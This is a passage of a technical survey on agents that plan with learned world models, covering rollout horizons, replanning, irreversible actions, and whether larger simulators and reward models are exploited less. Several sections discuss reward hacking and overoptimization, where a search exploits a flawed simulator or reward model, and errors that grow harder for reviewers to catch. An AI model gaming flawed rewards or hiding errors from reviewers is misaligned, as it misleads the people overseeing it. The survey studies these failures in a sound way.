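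In practice, one-step rollouts were hard to beat. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened rollouts from one step to 15, but one-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and those of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from. The trained policy's reward in the simulator closely tracked its real reward, which the simulator tended to underestimate across the tasks. Janner and colleagues conclude that a policy may not exploit the simulator at all if rollouts are short enough.

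### How long a horizon is safe

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also derives a limit on the horizon. Its earlier result was that an imperfect simulator almost always reverses the true order of some pair of policies if the agent may use any policy. The main theorem extends this, with the same exceptions, to much smaller sets, such as all nearly optimal policies.

A policy sets the probability of each action in each state. If real and simulated value don't always increase in the same direction as these probabilities change, some small change raises one and lowers the other. The policies before and after that change are a reversed pair, because real value ranks them in one order and simulated value in the other. If the two directions agree everywhere, the two rankings are the same.

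Skalse and colleagues had defined reward hacking in the same way in 2022, with two reward functions in place of the simulator and reality. The argument about dials covers both cases because it needs only two ways of valuing a policy. The cases differ when the agent chooses from a finite list of policies. Apart from degenerate cases, there is always some imperfect reward function that never reverses the ranking of two policies on the list, but the paper shows that simulators have no matching guarantee.

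The theorem doesn't imply that a web agent comparing ten clicks must face a ranking reversal. The paper gives a counterexample, a task with three policies that every possible simulator ranks correctly.

A reversal can also be too small to matter. The paper calls a simulator $\varepsilon$-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, reality prefers one by more than $\varepsilon$ and the simulator prefers the other by more than $\varepsilon$. It proves that this can't happen when the effective horizon is at most

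$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ as much as an immediate one, and the effective horizon is $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$. The simulator's error, $\delta$, is the largest difference between the simulated and real probabilities of any set of outcomes, across all states and actions.

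The proof uses a known result that the simulator misjudges a policy's value by at most

$$B = h-\frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}.$$

If a simulator reverses the order of two policies, and the gap between them exceeds $\varepsilon$ in both the true and the simulated values, its errors on the two policies must add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, so $B$ must exceed $\varepsilon$. $H$ is the horizon at which $B$ equals $\varepsilon$.

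For example, with an error of $\delta = 0.05$ and a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 1$, the largest possible reward for one step, the safe horizon is about 5.5 steps. At an effective horizon of 30, the same error allows reversals of up to 17.8. Suppose one button keeps the agent in a state with a reward of 1 per step, while another has a 5% chance of sending it to a dead end with no reward. If the simulator mixes up the two buttons, the agent presses the risky one, expecting a total reward of 30 but getting 12.2 on average. Limiting reversals to 1 at this horizon would require reducing the simulator's error to about 0.12%. As a rule of thumb, doubling the horizon requires an error four times smaller.

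The formula describes the worst case. In two exploitable examples with an effective horizon of 10, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the theorem's bounds were 8.8 and 8.5. The formula also depends on the single worst prediction. If a language model is certain and wrong about one button anywhere on a shopping site, then $\delta = 1$ and the safe horizon falls to $1+\varepsilon$. The formula is therefore a poor guide for setting a web agent's horizon, though it shows how quickly small errors add up.

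The theorem also compares the simulator with reality over the same horizon. An agent that plans five steps ahead may correctly rank actions by their results over those five steps and still choose badly if the user cares about an outcome thirty steps away.

### Why longer rollouts can work better

Alrasheed and colleagues found a case in which longer rollouts helped despite compounding errors. They tested a simulated robot arm on 16 tasks that took an expert 16 to 53 steps, such as opening a drawer. As with DINO-WM, the planner compared predicted image features with those of a goal image. The table gives success rates over 320 episodes.

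| Imagined steps | Target | No new observations (%) | Replanning every step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | finished task | 23 | 30 |
| 30 | finished task | 36 | 52 |
| 30, same computation as 5 | finished task | – | 47 |
| 5 | expert's position five steps ahead | – | 76 |

With five-step rollouts, replanning raised success by only 7 points. Using longer rollouts raised success more, even when the planner tried only 17 candidates per round instead of 100 to keep the computation equal.

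This happens because the scorer measures the distance between the goal and the closest imagined state. If the goal is twenty steps away and the rollout covers five, good and bad candidates end up at similar distances. A good plan may even move away from the goal at first, for example to position the gripper before a grasp. On a drawer-closing task with a target twenty steps ahead, the scorer ranked the expert's movements behind about 75% of random ones with five-step rollouts, but first every time with twenty-step rollouts.

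Alrasheed and colleagues then replaced the learned simulator with the physics engine, which makes no prediction errors. With five-step rollouts, success was 92% when the target was five steps ahead and 41% when it was twenty steps ahead. The learned simulator reached 40% at twenty steps, so better predictions would have helped little at that distance.

Compounding errors still appeared to hurt planning with the learned simulator. On eight of the tasks, lengthening rollouts from five to twenty steps raised success from 17% to 37% with the learned simulator and from 4% to 55% with the physics engine. The two planners measured distance differently, which may explain part of this gap.

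Most of the movements such a planner samples are useless for the task. Alrasheed and colleagues also had a trained robot policy propose eight action sequences and used the simulator to choose among them. The success rate over the 16 tasks rose from 65% to 77%, and it did not fall on any task. On seven of the tasks, scoring the proposals with the simulator produced 82% of the gain from scoring the same proposals with the physics engine.

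Unlike the policy, the selector received nearby targets from an expert's solution to the same episode, which gave it an advantage. Those targets alone weren't enough, since an untrained simulator with the same targets did worse than the policy. Selection also needed good proposals. On tasks with new objects or motions, it raised the policy's success rate only from 2.5% to 6.2%.

### What replanning corrects

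Robot planners commonly replan at every step to limit accumulated prediction error, as *AdaReP* (2026) notes, but each new plan requires many calls to the simulator. The benefit of replanning this often varies a lot. *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (2026) found that planning at every step led to about 20% more success than planning every five steps, mostly because planning every five steps failed badly in a few cases. In most of its experiments, planning every five steps lowered success only slightly.

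Yin and colleagues let a planner execute a whole plan, observe the result and plan again, for up to three rounds. On the Wall and maze tasks, failures fell from 179 to 33 out of 600 episodes. On PushT, the block-pushing task, they fell only from 23 to 19 out of 150.

When frequent replanning helps, the benefit may come from the extra computation rather than from correcting the simulator's errors. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics*, tested ten learned simulators on 64 short versions of PushT. The planner solved 33.7 tasks on average when it replanned at every step and 16.8 when it replanned every four steps. Replanning at every step also uses about four times as much computation. When they gave the four-step planner the same amount, by increasing its search from two rounds to eight, it solved 34.2 tasks.

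They also replaced the learned simulator with the physics engine, which left almost no prediction error to correct. Replanning at every step solved 60 tasks and replanning every four steps solved 42, a difference as large as with the learned simulator. Replanning must therefore have helped in some way other than correcting prediction errors. Each new plan is another search, and it reaches further into the task because the block has already moved.

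The evidence isn't conclusive. Zhang and colleagues did not plan the eight-round comparison in advance, and when they spent the extra computation on more candidates instead, the slower schedule solved only 23.5 tasks. They also didn't test replanning at every step with eight rounds, which might have done even better.

An agent could save computation by replanning only when something looks wrong. *AdaReP* replans when the real state drifts too far from the predicted one, and it reports far fewer simulator calls with little loss of performance. Zhang and colleagues tested four simpler triggers, including one based on drift. None solved clearly more tasks than a schedule copied from a different task, which matched the trigger's replanning frequency at each stage of the episode. The triggers seem to have helped mostly by replanning more often early, when most successes were decided, rather than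 by detecting when a particular plan had gone wrong.

### An order the agent can't take back

Replanning comes too late if the first action does lasting harm. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's beliefs, which it can always discard, from the changes it has made to the outside world. Fetching a web page makes no such change, so there is nothing to undo. An action counts as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if doing so would take too many resources.

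Suppose an agent has 30 steps to order a disk for delivery to the user's new address. Going through the basket takes five steps and lets the agent check the address. A "Buy now" button takes one step, but 20% of the time it sends the disk to the old address. If we count that failure as 30 steps, "Buy now" takes $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 30 = 6.8$ steps on average, so the basket is better. But a simulator that returns only the most likely result shows an order with the correct address after one step, so the agent clicks "Buy now". If the confirmation page then shows the old address, the agent can replan, but only to try to fix an order it has already placed.

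Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues built similar choices into simulated tasks in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026). In one, an agent can cross thin ice, which often breaks, or take a longer way around. They trained the simulator to minimize squared error, so it predicts the average of the possible outcomes. That average lies somewhere between crossing safely and falling in and doesn't show the fall.

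On four such tasks, a planner that used this single prediction succeeded at least 99.5% of the time with the hazard switched off. With the hazard on, it succeeded 67.9% of the time, even though it regularly observed the real state and replanned. Sampling eight possible futures for each plan raised success to 88.9%. Searching at least 20 times as many candidate plans with the single prediction helped on only one of the four tasks.

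Chowdhury and colleagues also had to change the scorer. They trained a new one to estimate how many steps the agent still needs, which can be a very large number after it falls through the ice. The original scorer measured distance, so it could rate a fallen agent highly for being close to the goal. Sampling several futures added about 21 points on average with the new scorer, compared with only 6.5 with the original.

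Their full method also lets later actions depend on what the agent will observe. It did worse than the original planner on a task where a block could fall into a pit (13.5% against 37.5%). The safe route around the pit was usually too long for the method's five-step horizon. Sampling also requires a simulator that gives the bad outcome a realistic probability. If the shopping simulator never generates the old address, all eight samples will show the correct one.

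### The same mistake after every observation

A new observation corrects the agent's information about the current state, but not the simulator's rules for what happens next. Suppose a shopping site has a checkbox labelled "512 GB" that filters the products only after the user clicks "Apply". The simulator predicts that clicking the checkbox filters the list at once, so this action scores 0.7 and clicking "Apply" scores 0.5. The agent clicks the checkbox and sees that the list hasn't changed. When it replans, the simulator makes the same prediction, so the agent clicks the checkbox again, which unchecks it.

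A limit on repeated actions would end this loop, but the agent still wouldn't have found the disk. To make progress, the agent has to use the failed prediction, either by keeping it in the simulator's prompt or by adding it to the training data, much as LM2LM added the real results of its top-rated experiments.

Zhang and colleagues saw the effect of a recurring error when they made the table more slippery. They had trained the simulator on a table where the block stopped almost as soon as the disc did, but in the new tests the block kept sliding. With replanning at every step, the number of solved tasks fell from 33.7 to between 4.0 and 23.0, depending on how slippery the table was. A planner that used the physics engine still solved 44 to 56, so most tasks remained solvable. The learned planner was given the block's position after every step but kept mispredicting how far it would slide.

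### What the last imagined step leaves out

With a short horizon, the scorer has to judge everything that happens after the rollout ends. If the rollout covers $k$ steps, the predicted value of an action is

$$\hat v(a)=\sum_{t=1}^{k}\hat r_t+\hat V(\hat s_k),$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward at step $t$ and $\hat V(\hat s_k)$ is the scorer's estimate of what can still follow from the last imagined state. Reducing $k$ leaves fewer steps for the simulator to get wrong but makes the result depend more on $\hat V$.

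Short training rollouts involve the same trade-off. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes branched rollouts as using the simulator only near states the agent has visited and using a separately learned value estimate to account for long-term consequences. Without that estimate, the agent becomes short-sighted. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that in the extreme case, the policy that maximizes imagined rewards ignores the future entirely.

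Suppose the user of the shopping site wants the cheapest disk including delivery. Disk A costs \$40 plus \$15 for delivery, and disk B costs \$48 with free delivery. The site shows delivery charges only at checkout, three clicks after the product page. Even if a one-step simulator predicts both product pages perfectly, a scorer that compares the visible prices will choose A, which costs \$7 more in total. Replanning doesn't help on the next two pages, since they also match the predictions. At checkout the agent sees the \$55 total, but to correct its choice it has to remember disk B and find out its full price.

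A four-step rollout would reach the checkout page, but the simulator would then have to predict the delivery charge. If it predicts \$5 for disk A, the agent makes the same choice, but because of a simulator error instead of a scorer error. The better horizon therefore depends on whether the simulator or the scorer predicts delivery charges more accurately.

One-step rollouts worked best for WebDreamer, while Alrasheed and colleagues' robot needed longer ones. This may be partly because the two systems judge progress differently. A language model can often recognize that a page of disk drives is a step towards buying a disk, while a score based on the distance between images gives little credit for moving a gripper away from the goal to reach a handle. The impossible imagined clicks that Gu and colleagues found may also help explain why shorter rollouts suited WebDreamer.

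### Plans tested only in imagination

An agent that never executes its plans gets none of these corrections. *FLEX-WAM* (Khorrambakht, Amigo and colleagues, 2026) combined a world action model with a tree search to make long plans for a puzzle in which a simulated robot arm presses buttons to change a board of lights. The search found a plan in 80 of 100 attempts, and the plans averaged 157 video frames.

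The researchers counted a plan as successful if its last imagined frame showed the finished puzzle, and they left real execution to future work. The 80% is therefore not an estimate of how often the robot would solve the puzzle. The search also stopped as soon as any imagined branch reached the goal, so a simulation error that completed the puzzle would have counted as a solution. For comparison, Ni and colleagues' Diplomacy plans succeeded about half as often in the real game as in the simulator.

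In a separate demonstration, Khorrambakht and colleagues compared predictions with reality. They trained a model on two hours of recordings from a two-armed robot, then had the robot make exploratory movements while the model predicted the result of each one. In one case, the model predicted an image with a box for the robot to pick up, but the camera showed no such box. They propose using such mismatches to choose new training examples and to warn a human operator, but had not yet retrained the model on them.

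## Whether larger simulators are exploited less

A larger simulator usually predicts better on average, but a planner executes only the action that its search rates highest. To learn whether planners exploit larger simulators less, researchers have to compare the simulator's error on that action with its error on ordinary actions.

### A measurement that separates the two hypotheses

Suppose simulators of several sizes each rate the same list of $N$ candidates. For each simulator, the researchers execute the candidate $w$ with the highest prediction and a candidate $r$ picked at random from the list. The excess overestimation is

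$$G_N = E[\hat v_w - v_w] - E[\hat v_r - v_r].$$

Subtracting the random candidate's overestimation removes any upward bias that applies equally to every action. In the ten-button example, simulator A overrates every button by 0.2, so its excess is zero. Simulator B overrates the chosen button by 0.7 and a random one by 0.07 on average, so its excess is 0.63. The same scorer should rate the real and imagined outcomes, so that the scorer's mistakes don't count as simulator errors. The test also needs an environment that can return to a saved state, such as a physics engine or a self-hosted website.

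If scale reduces exploitation, $G_N$ should shrink as simulators grow. If scale mostly makes errors harder to notice, accuracy and realism should improve while either $G_N$ stays about the same or reviewers of the imagined outcomes catch fewer failures. Both effects can occur together. Suppose the chosen action fails 20% of the time with a small simulator, and reviewers spot 80% of those failures in advance. Then 4% of decisions end in a failure that reviewers missed. If a larger simulator halves the failure rate to 10% but reviewers spot only 40% of failures, the rate of missed failures rises to 6% of decisions.

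Zhang and Li made a similar comparison in their study of visual planners, using candidates from the last round of a search. After a small search, the top-scored candidate succeeded far more often than a random one. After a wide search, the two succeeded at similar rates. But they measured success rather than overestimation, and the earlier rounds had already selected the "random" candidates for high scores. Measuring $G_N$ requires a random candidate from the original list.

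A simulator's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well an agent can plan with it. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three trained versions of one simulator on a navigation task, and the version with the lowest one-step error was the worst for planning towards distant goals. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) found that simulators with about the same average error over five steps could differ in planning success. Success rates are a more relevant measure, but as Yin and colleagues point out, they measure the simulator and the planner together.

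### Better predictions and longer lists

The measurement holds $N$ fixed because considering more candidates can offset the benefit of a more accurate simulator. Suppose all candidates are equally good, and a new simulator halves the standard deviation of the errors while using less compute. If the agent uses the saved compute to consider 10,000 candidates instead of 10, the expected largest error rises from 1.54 to 1.93 times the original standard deviation. With just under 600 candidates, it would be the same as before.

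When candidates differ in value, the longer list also contains better actions. The table uses the earlier example, in which true values vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Error (standard deviation) | Candidates | Overestimation, equal values | Overestimation, varying values | Value obtained, varying values | Regret, varying values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.154 | 0.109 | 0.61 | 0.045 |
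| 0.05 | 10 | 0.077 | 0.034 | 0.64 | 0.016 |
| 0.05 | 10,000 | 0.193 | 0.086 | 0.84 | 0.041 |

With ten candidates, the better simulator cuts regret by almost two thirds. With the longer list, regret rises most of the way back to its earlier level, but the agent obtains much more than before. These results again depend on errors being modest and similar across candidates.

### Video generators of different sizes

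*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of video generators in the same planning loop. In simulated buildings, a 72-billion-parameter vision-language model proposed plans, and a generator predicted what the agent would see after each one. In the recognition task, the agent had to identify an object partly hidden or visible only from an awkward angle. In the navigation task, it had to reach the viewpoint of a given photo. The table shows success rates in percent for some of the generators, before and after further training on actions and the views that followed them.

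| Generator | Parameters (billions) | Recognition, before | Recognition, after | Navigation, before | Navigation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.3 | – | 35.4 | – |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.5 | 57.7 | 61.0 | 40.3 | 43.1 |
| Wan2.2, small | 5 | 55.4 | 56.3 | 38.9 | 38.9 |
| Wan2.2, large | 14 (active) | 59.5 | 62.4 | 43.1 | 46.5 |
| Wan2.1 | 14 | 58.3 | 62.6 | 38.2 | 45.1 |

The larger Wan2.2 did better than the 5-billion-parameter version in every column. Before the extra training, it had 23 more successes in 551 recognition episodes and six more in 144 navigation episodes. But Stable Video Diffusion, the smallest generator in the table, also beat the smaller Wan2.2 in every column, so size predicts performance poorly across model families.

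Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding action data helps more than upgrading the video generator. As the number of training examples grew from 400 to 80,000, recognition rose from 60.3% to 63.3% with Wan2.1 and from 56.8% to 61.0% with Stable Video Diffusion. The large version of Wan2.2 had trained on far more web video than Wan2.1, but the two performed about equally after 40,000 examples. Because both models use 14 billion parameters at a time, this comparison tests the effect of pretraining more than the effect of size. Zhang and colleagues also say that larger models benefit more from action data, but over the whole range the smaller Stable Video Diffusion gained 4.2 points and the larger Wan2.1 gained 3.1.

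Raising the average number of predictions per episode from 3 to 11 also helped, increasing recognition with Stable Video Diffusion from 53.4% to 61.0%. Eleven predictions is still a very small search, so this result doesn't show what would happen with thousands of candidates. In robot manipulation, where the generator had to predict contact between objects, the best one raised success only from 44.5% to 46.5%, or by four episodes in 200. Zhang and colleagues report success but not how much the agent overestimated its chosen plans.

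### The strongest results for scale

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) varied size much more systematically in *RoboJEPA*, training simulators with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. Like DINO-WM, these simulators predict image features, and the planner works towards a goal image. All sizes used the same image encoder, and the planner's settings for each robot stayed the same except for longer horizons on harder tasks.

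Prediction error fell so regularly with training computation that a curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of models with 4 and 8 billion. Planning also improved. On a real robot arm, increasing the simulator from 4 to 8 billion parameters raised success from 60% to 67% at grasping, from 30% to 50% at lifting an object, and from 21% to 27% at picking it up and placing it elsewhere. Planners with the smaller simulators often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object, while those with simulators of at least 2 billion parameters kept it closed.

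Size helped less reliably when training didn't match how the planner used the simulator. In one simulated task, the arm had to reach around a kitchen appliance. When simulators were trained to predict only two steps from their own output, smaller ones often beat larger ones. The 300-million-parameter model, for example, did better than the 1-billion-parameter one. Zholus and colleagues then used ten-step predictions and higher-resolution images in the final phase of training, and results improved steadily with computation. Simulators below 300 million parameters still tended to leave the arm stuck on the wrong side of the appliance.

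These results make it hard to argue that making a simulator larger only hides its errors. With nearly the same search, a planner that succeeds more often in the real world must be choosing better actions. But Zholus and colleagues don't compare predicted with real values at each simulator size, so the remaining failures could still come from the actions the simulator overrates most, even as success rates rise.

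In other comparisons, larger simulators helped less. Alrasheed and colleagues tested a predictor 81 times larger, which didn't extend the planning range, but with 306 million parameters it would be one of the smaller RoboJEPA models. A Qwen2-VL model ten times larger clearly helped WebDreamer on only one of three benchmarks. Larger Qwen3 models were barely better than smaller ones at predicting Diplomacy boards when they weren't given the opponents' orders.

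### Correct replies that conceal wrong states

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that errors become harder to notice. It tested language models on 400 tool calls in 167 small software environments, such as a system for managing mutual funds. The model received the call, the code that handles it and the stored data, and had to predict the software's reply and every change to the data. A program ran the code to obtain the correct answers.

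The table shows results for four Qwen3.5 models, without extended reasoning, on the 300 calls that change the data. The last column is calculated from the two before it. For example, if 56% of replies are correct but only 6% of the resulting states are, at least 50% of the predictions must have a correct reply and a wrong state.

| Parameters (billions) | Correct reply (%) | Correct state (%) | Correct reply, wrong state (%) |
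|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | 15 | at most 0.3 |
| 9 | 2 | 18 | at most 2 |
| 27 | 56 | 6 | at least 50 |
| 397 (17 active) | 64 | 23 | at least 41 |

When a larger model gets the state wrong, an agent or reviewer who sees only its reply has no reason to suspect an error. In one case, a call to return rented equipment should have changed four fields and added a log entry. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the right reply but left out one of the field changes and the log entry. A planner that continues from this state will simulate its next steps with the wrong data.

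But formatting probably explains much of the contrast. Replies had to match exactly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got only 15% of the replies to failed calls right because it left out the structure around the message. If the small Qwen models lost points in the same way, a program that repaired the format would make their errors just as hard to notice. The drop in correct states at 27 billion parameters also isn't part of a steady trend, since the largest model did best.

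Training data again mattered more than size. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on 6,230 examples predicted 45.3% of all 400 states correctly, compared with 42.3% for the 397-billion-parameter model. Calls that changed many fields remained difficult, and when a call changed exactly five, none of the seven leading models that Liu and colleagues tested predicted more than 4% of the states correctly. The benchmark involves no choice among candidates, so it measures how visible errors are, not how often a planner would exploit them.

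### Physics outside the training range

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video generators from scratch on clips of simple moving shapes. A physics program produced the clips, so the researchers could calculate exactly how fast each ball should move. They varied the models from 22 to 310 million parameters and the training sets from 30,000 to 3 million clips.

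For a ball rolling at constant speed, the smallest model, trained on the least data, had a velocity error of 0.022 when the ball's size and speed were within the training range. The largest model, trained on the most data, had an error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 that the measuring method produced on perfect clips. Outside the training range, the largest model's error was 0.427, and adding data or parameters did not consistently reduce the error. The generated balls kept a consistent shape, so a wrong speed would not have looked like a rendering fault.

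Kang and colleagues found that the models copied the most similar training examples instead of learning a general law. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a model could make a slow ball suddenly reverse. A planner that considers unusual movements might therefore find large errors in a simulator that is almost perfect on ordinary ones.

Scale did help with new combinations of familiar objects. For scenes of falling and colliding objects, the researchers increased the number of object combinations in training from 6 to 60 and the number of clips from 600,000 to 6 million. The share of generated clips that were physically implausible fell from 67% to 10% for unseen combinations. Many of an agent's unusual actions are probably also new combinations of familiar things, such as a familiar grasp on a familiar cup in a new kitchen. More varied training data can bring these actions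 within the simulator's support.

These models were small, but newer generators are also biased towards ordinary events. In *Dreaming in Distribution*, Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) collected 1,487 videos of real accidents and cut each one when the accident became unavoidable, for instance as a running child began to stumble. Without further guidance, the generators tended to continue with routine activity, a bias that makes risky actions look safe to a planner. Giving them text that another model had inferred from the earlier frames brought the continuations closer to what really happened. The study doesn't compare generators of different sizes, but its results are consistent with the flawless clips of robots succeeding at actions that should fail.

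### Overoptimized reward models

The best-known measurements of how exploitation changes with model size are of scorers rather than simulators. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and trained smaller ones, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences. They then selected answers using a small model and scored those answers with the large one. The gap between the two scores measures how much the selection exploited the small model, much as $G_N$ would for a simulator.

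For best-of-N, they found that the true score follows

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d^2 = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

Here $d$ measures the amount of selection, $\alpha$ the initial benefit and $\beta$ the harm from overoptimization. The true score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and then falls. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, and larger reward models led to higher true scores.

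Under the formula, a modest improvement in the model could let the planner search many more candidates before additional ones did harm. Suppose the peak is at $d = 1.5$, or about 25 candidates. If a better model halves $\beta$ and leaves $\alpha$ unchanged, the peak moves to $d = 3$, or about 22,000 candidates, and the highest true score doubles.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether a stronger proposer would exploit the reward model more. When a model with 6 billion parameters wrote the answers instead of one with 1.2 billion, the gap between the two scores was almost the same. They found weak evidence that reward models with equal error on held-out data were equally robust, regardless of how much of their accuracy came from size or from data. If simulators behave this way, ordinary improvements in accuracy should reduce exploitation. Simulators may behave differently, though, because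 they have to predict something that hasn't happened, while a reward model judges an answer that already exists.

Later work puts more emphasis on data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) derives a limit on the real gain that grows in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)},$$

where $M$ is the amount of preference data and $K$ the optimization effort. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, more optimization adds nothing. Doubling that threshold requires squaring the amount of data, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a million. The predicted dependence on data fitted best for reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters alike.

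*HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one altered to exploit typical weaknesses. The models preferred the good answer 68% to 84% of the time on average. On most types of attack, a model with 20 billion parameters did worse than some with 3 billion and 8 billion, but these models also differed in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models exploited flawed rewards less, but the exploitation rate was still 11.9% in the best setup, which used a model with 32 billion parameters.

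### When one model fills every role

An error does the most harm if the proposer, simulator and scorer all make it. Suppose one language model fills all three roles and has wrongly learned that a shop accepts a certain discount code. It may propose entering the code, predict a lower price and rate that outcome highly. If each component made this mistake independently in 10% of decisions, all three would make it in one decision in a thousand, but a shared source would raise that to one in ten.

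Unlike an error shared by all candidates, this one favours a single candidate.

A second prediction helps little when its errors are correlated with those of the first. If two predictions have errors of equal size with correlation $\rho$, averaging them multiplies the standard deviation of the error by $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$. This is a 29% reduction if the errors are independent, but only 5% if their correlation is 0.8. Averaging an unlimited number of predictions with that same correlation would reduce it by only 11%. The restatement effect in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* is a similar case.

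Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. In one EnvSimBench case, a call submitted three valid wildlife observations, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 all rejected them for supposedly invalid latitudes, although the code contained no such rule. In the equipment example, four models from four companies gave the same wrong status, a plausible word that didn't appear in the code. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the models' general knowledge overriding the code they were given. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and running the code is a better check than asking another model. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often models make the same error.

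Larger simulators could be exploited either less or more. Larger models may make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of the remaining ones in common, especially if they learn the same assumptions from similar data. A reviewer model from the same family would then become less useful for catching the simulator's mistakes as the simulator improved.

### What each side can claim

The argument that larger simulators are exploited less rests on both the regret bound and the robot results. Under the bound, a simulator that is accurate about the chosen action and the best action leaves little to exploit, however long the planner searches. Training larger models on more varied data also makes many unfamiliar actions familiar. On this view, hard-to-detect errors matter little if they are rare or too small to change the decision.

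On the other hand, larger simulators may not be exploited less, because search finds whatever errors remain. More parameters don't supply missing information about failed grasps or an opponent's secret orders, and more realistic predictions remove the clues that reviewers would use to spot errors. In Diplomacy, GPT-6-Sol predicted boards better than GPT-6-Luna but overestimated the value of its plans more. People may also respond to better simulators by allowing longer searches, less frequent checks and actions that are harder to undo. Total harm could then grow even if each decision became safer.

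The robot results favor the view that larger simulators are exploited less, at least for actions that the training data cover well. The opposing view is stronger for rare actions, where the remedy seems to be data about those actions rather than size alone. Neither the robot results nor EnvSimBench settles what happens to the errors that a long search selects.

A decisive experiment would train simulators of several sizes on the same data, give them identical candidate lists, and measure $G_N$ and regret from ten candidates to 10,000. It should also compare simulators at equal compute, with the small one rating more candidates than the large one. People who don't know which plans failed should review the imagined outcomes, and their false-alarm rate should be the same for every simulator size. Replacing the proposer or scorer with a model from another family would show how much of the remaining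 error the components share. The Diplomacy engine and the simulated kitchens already allow most of this.
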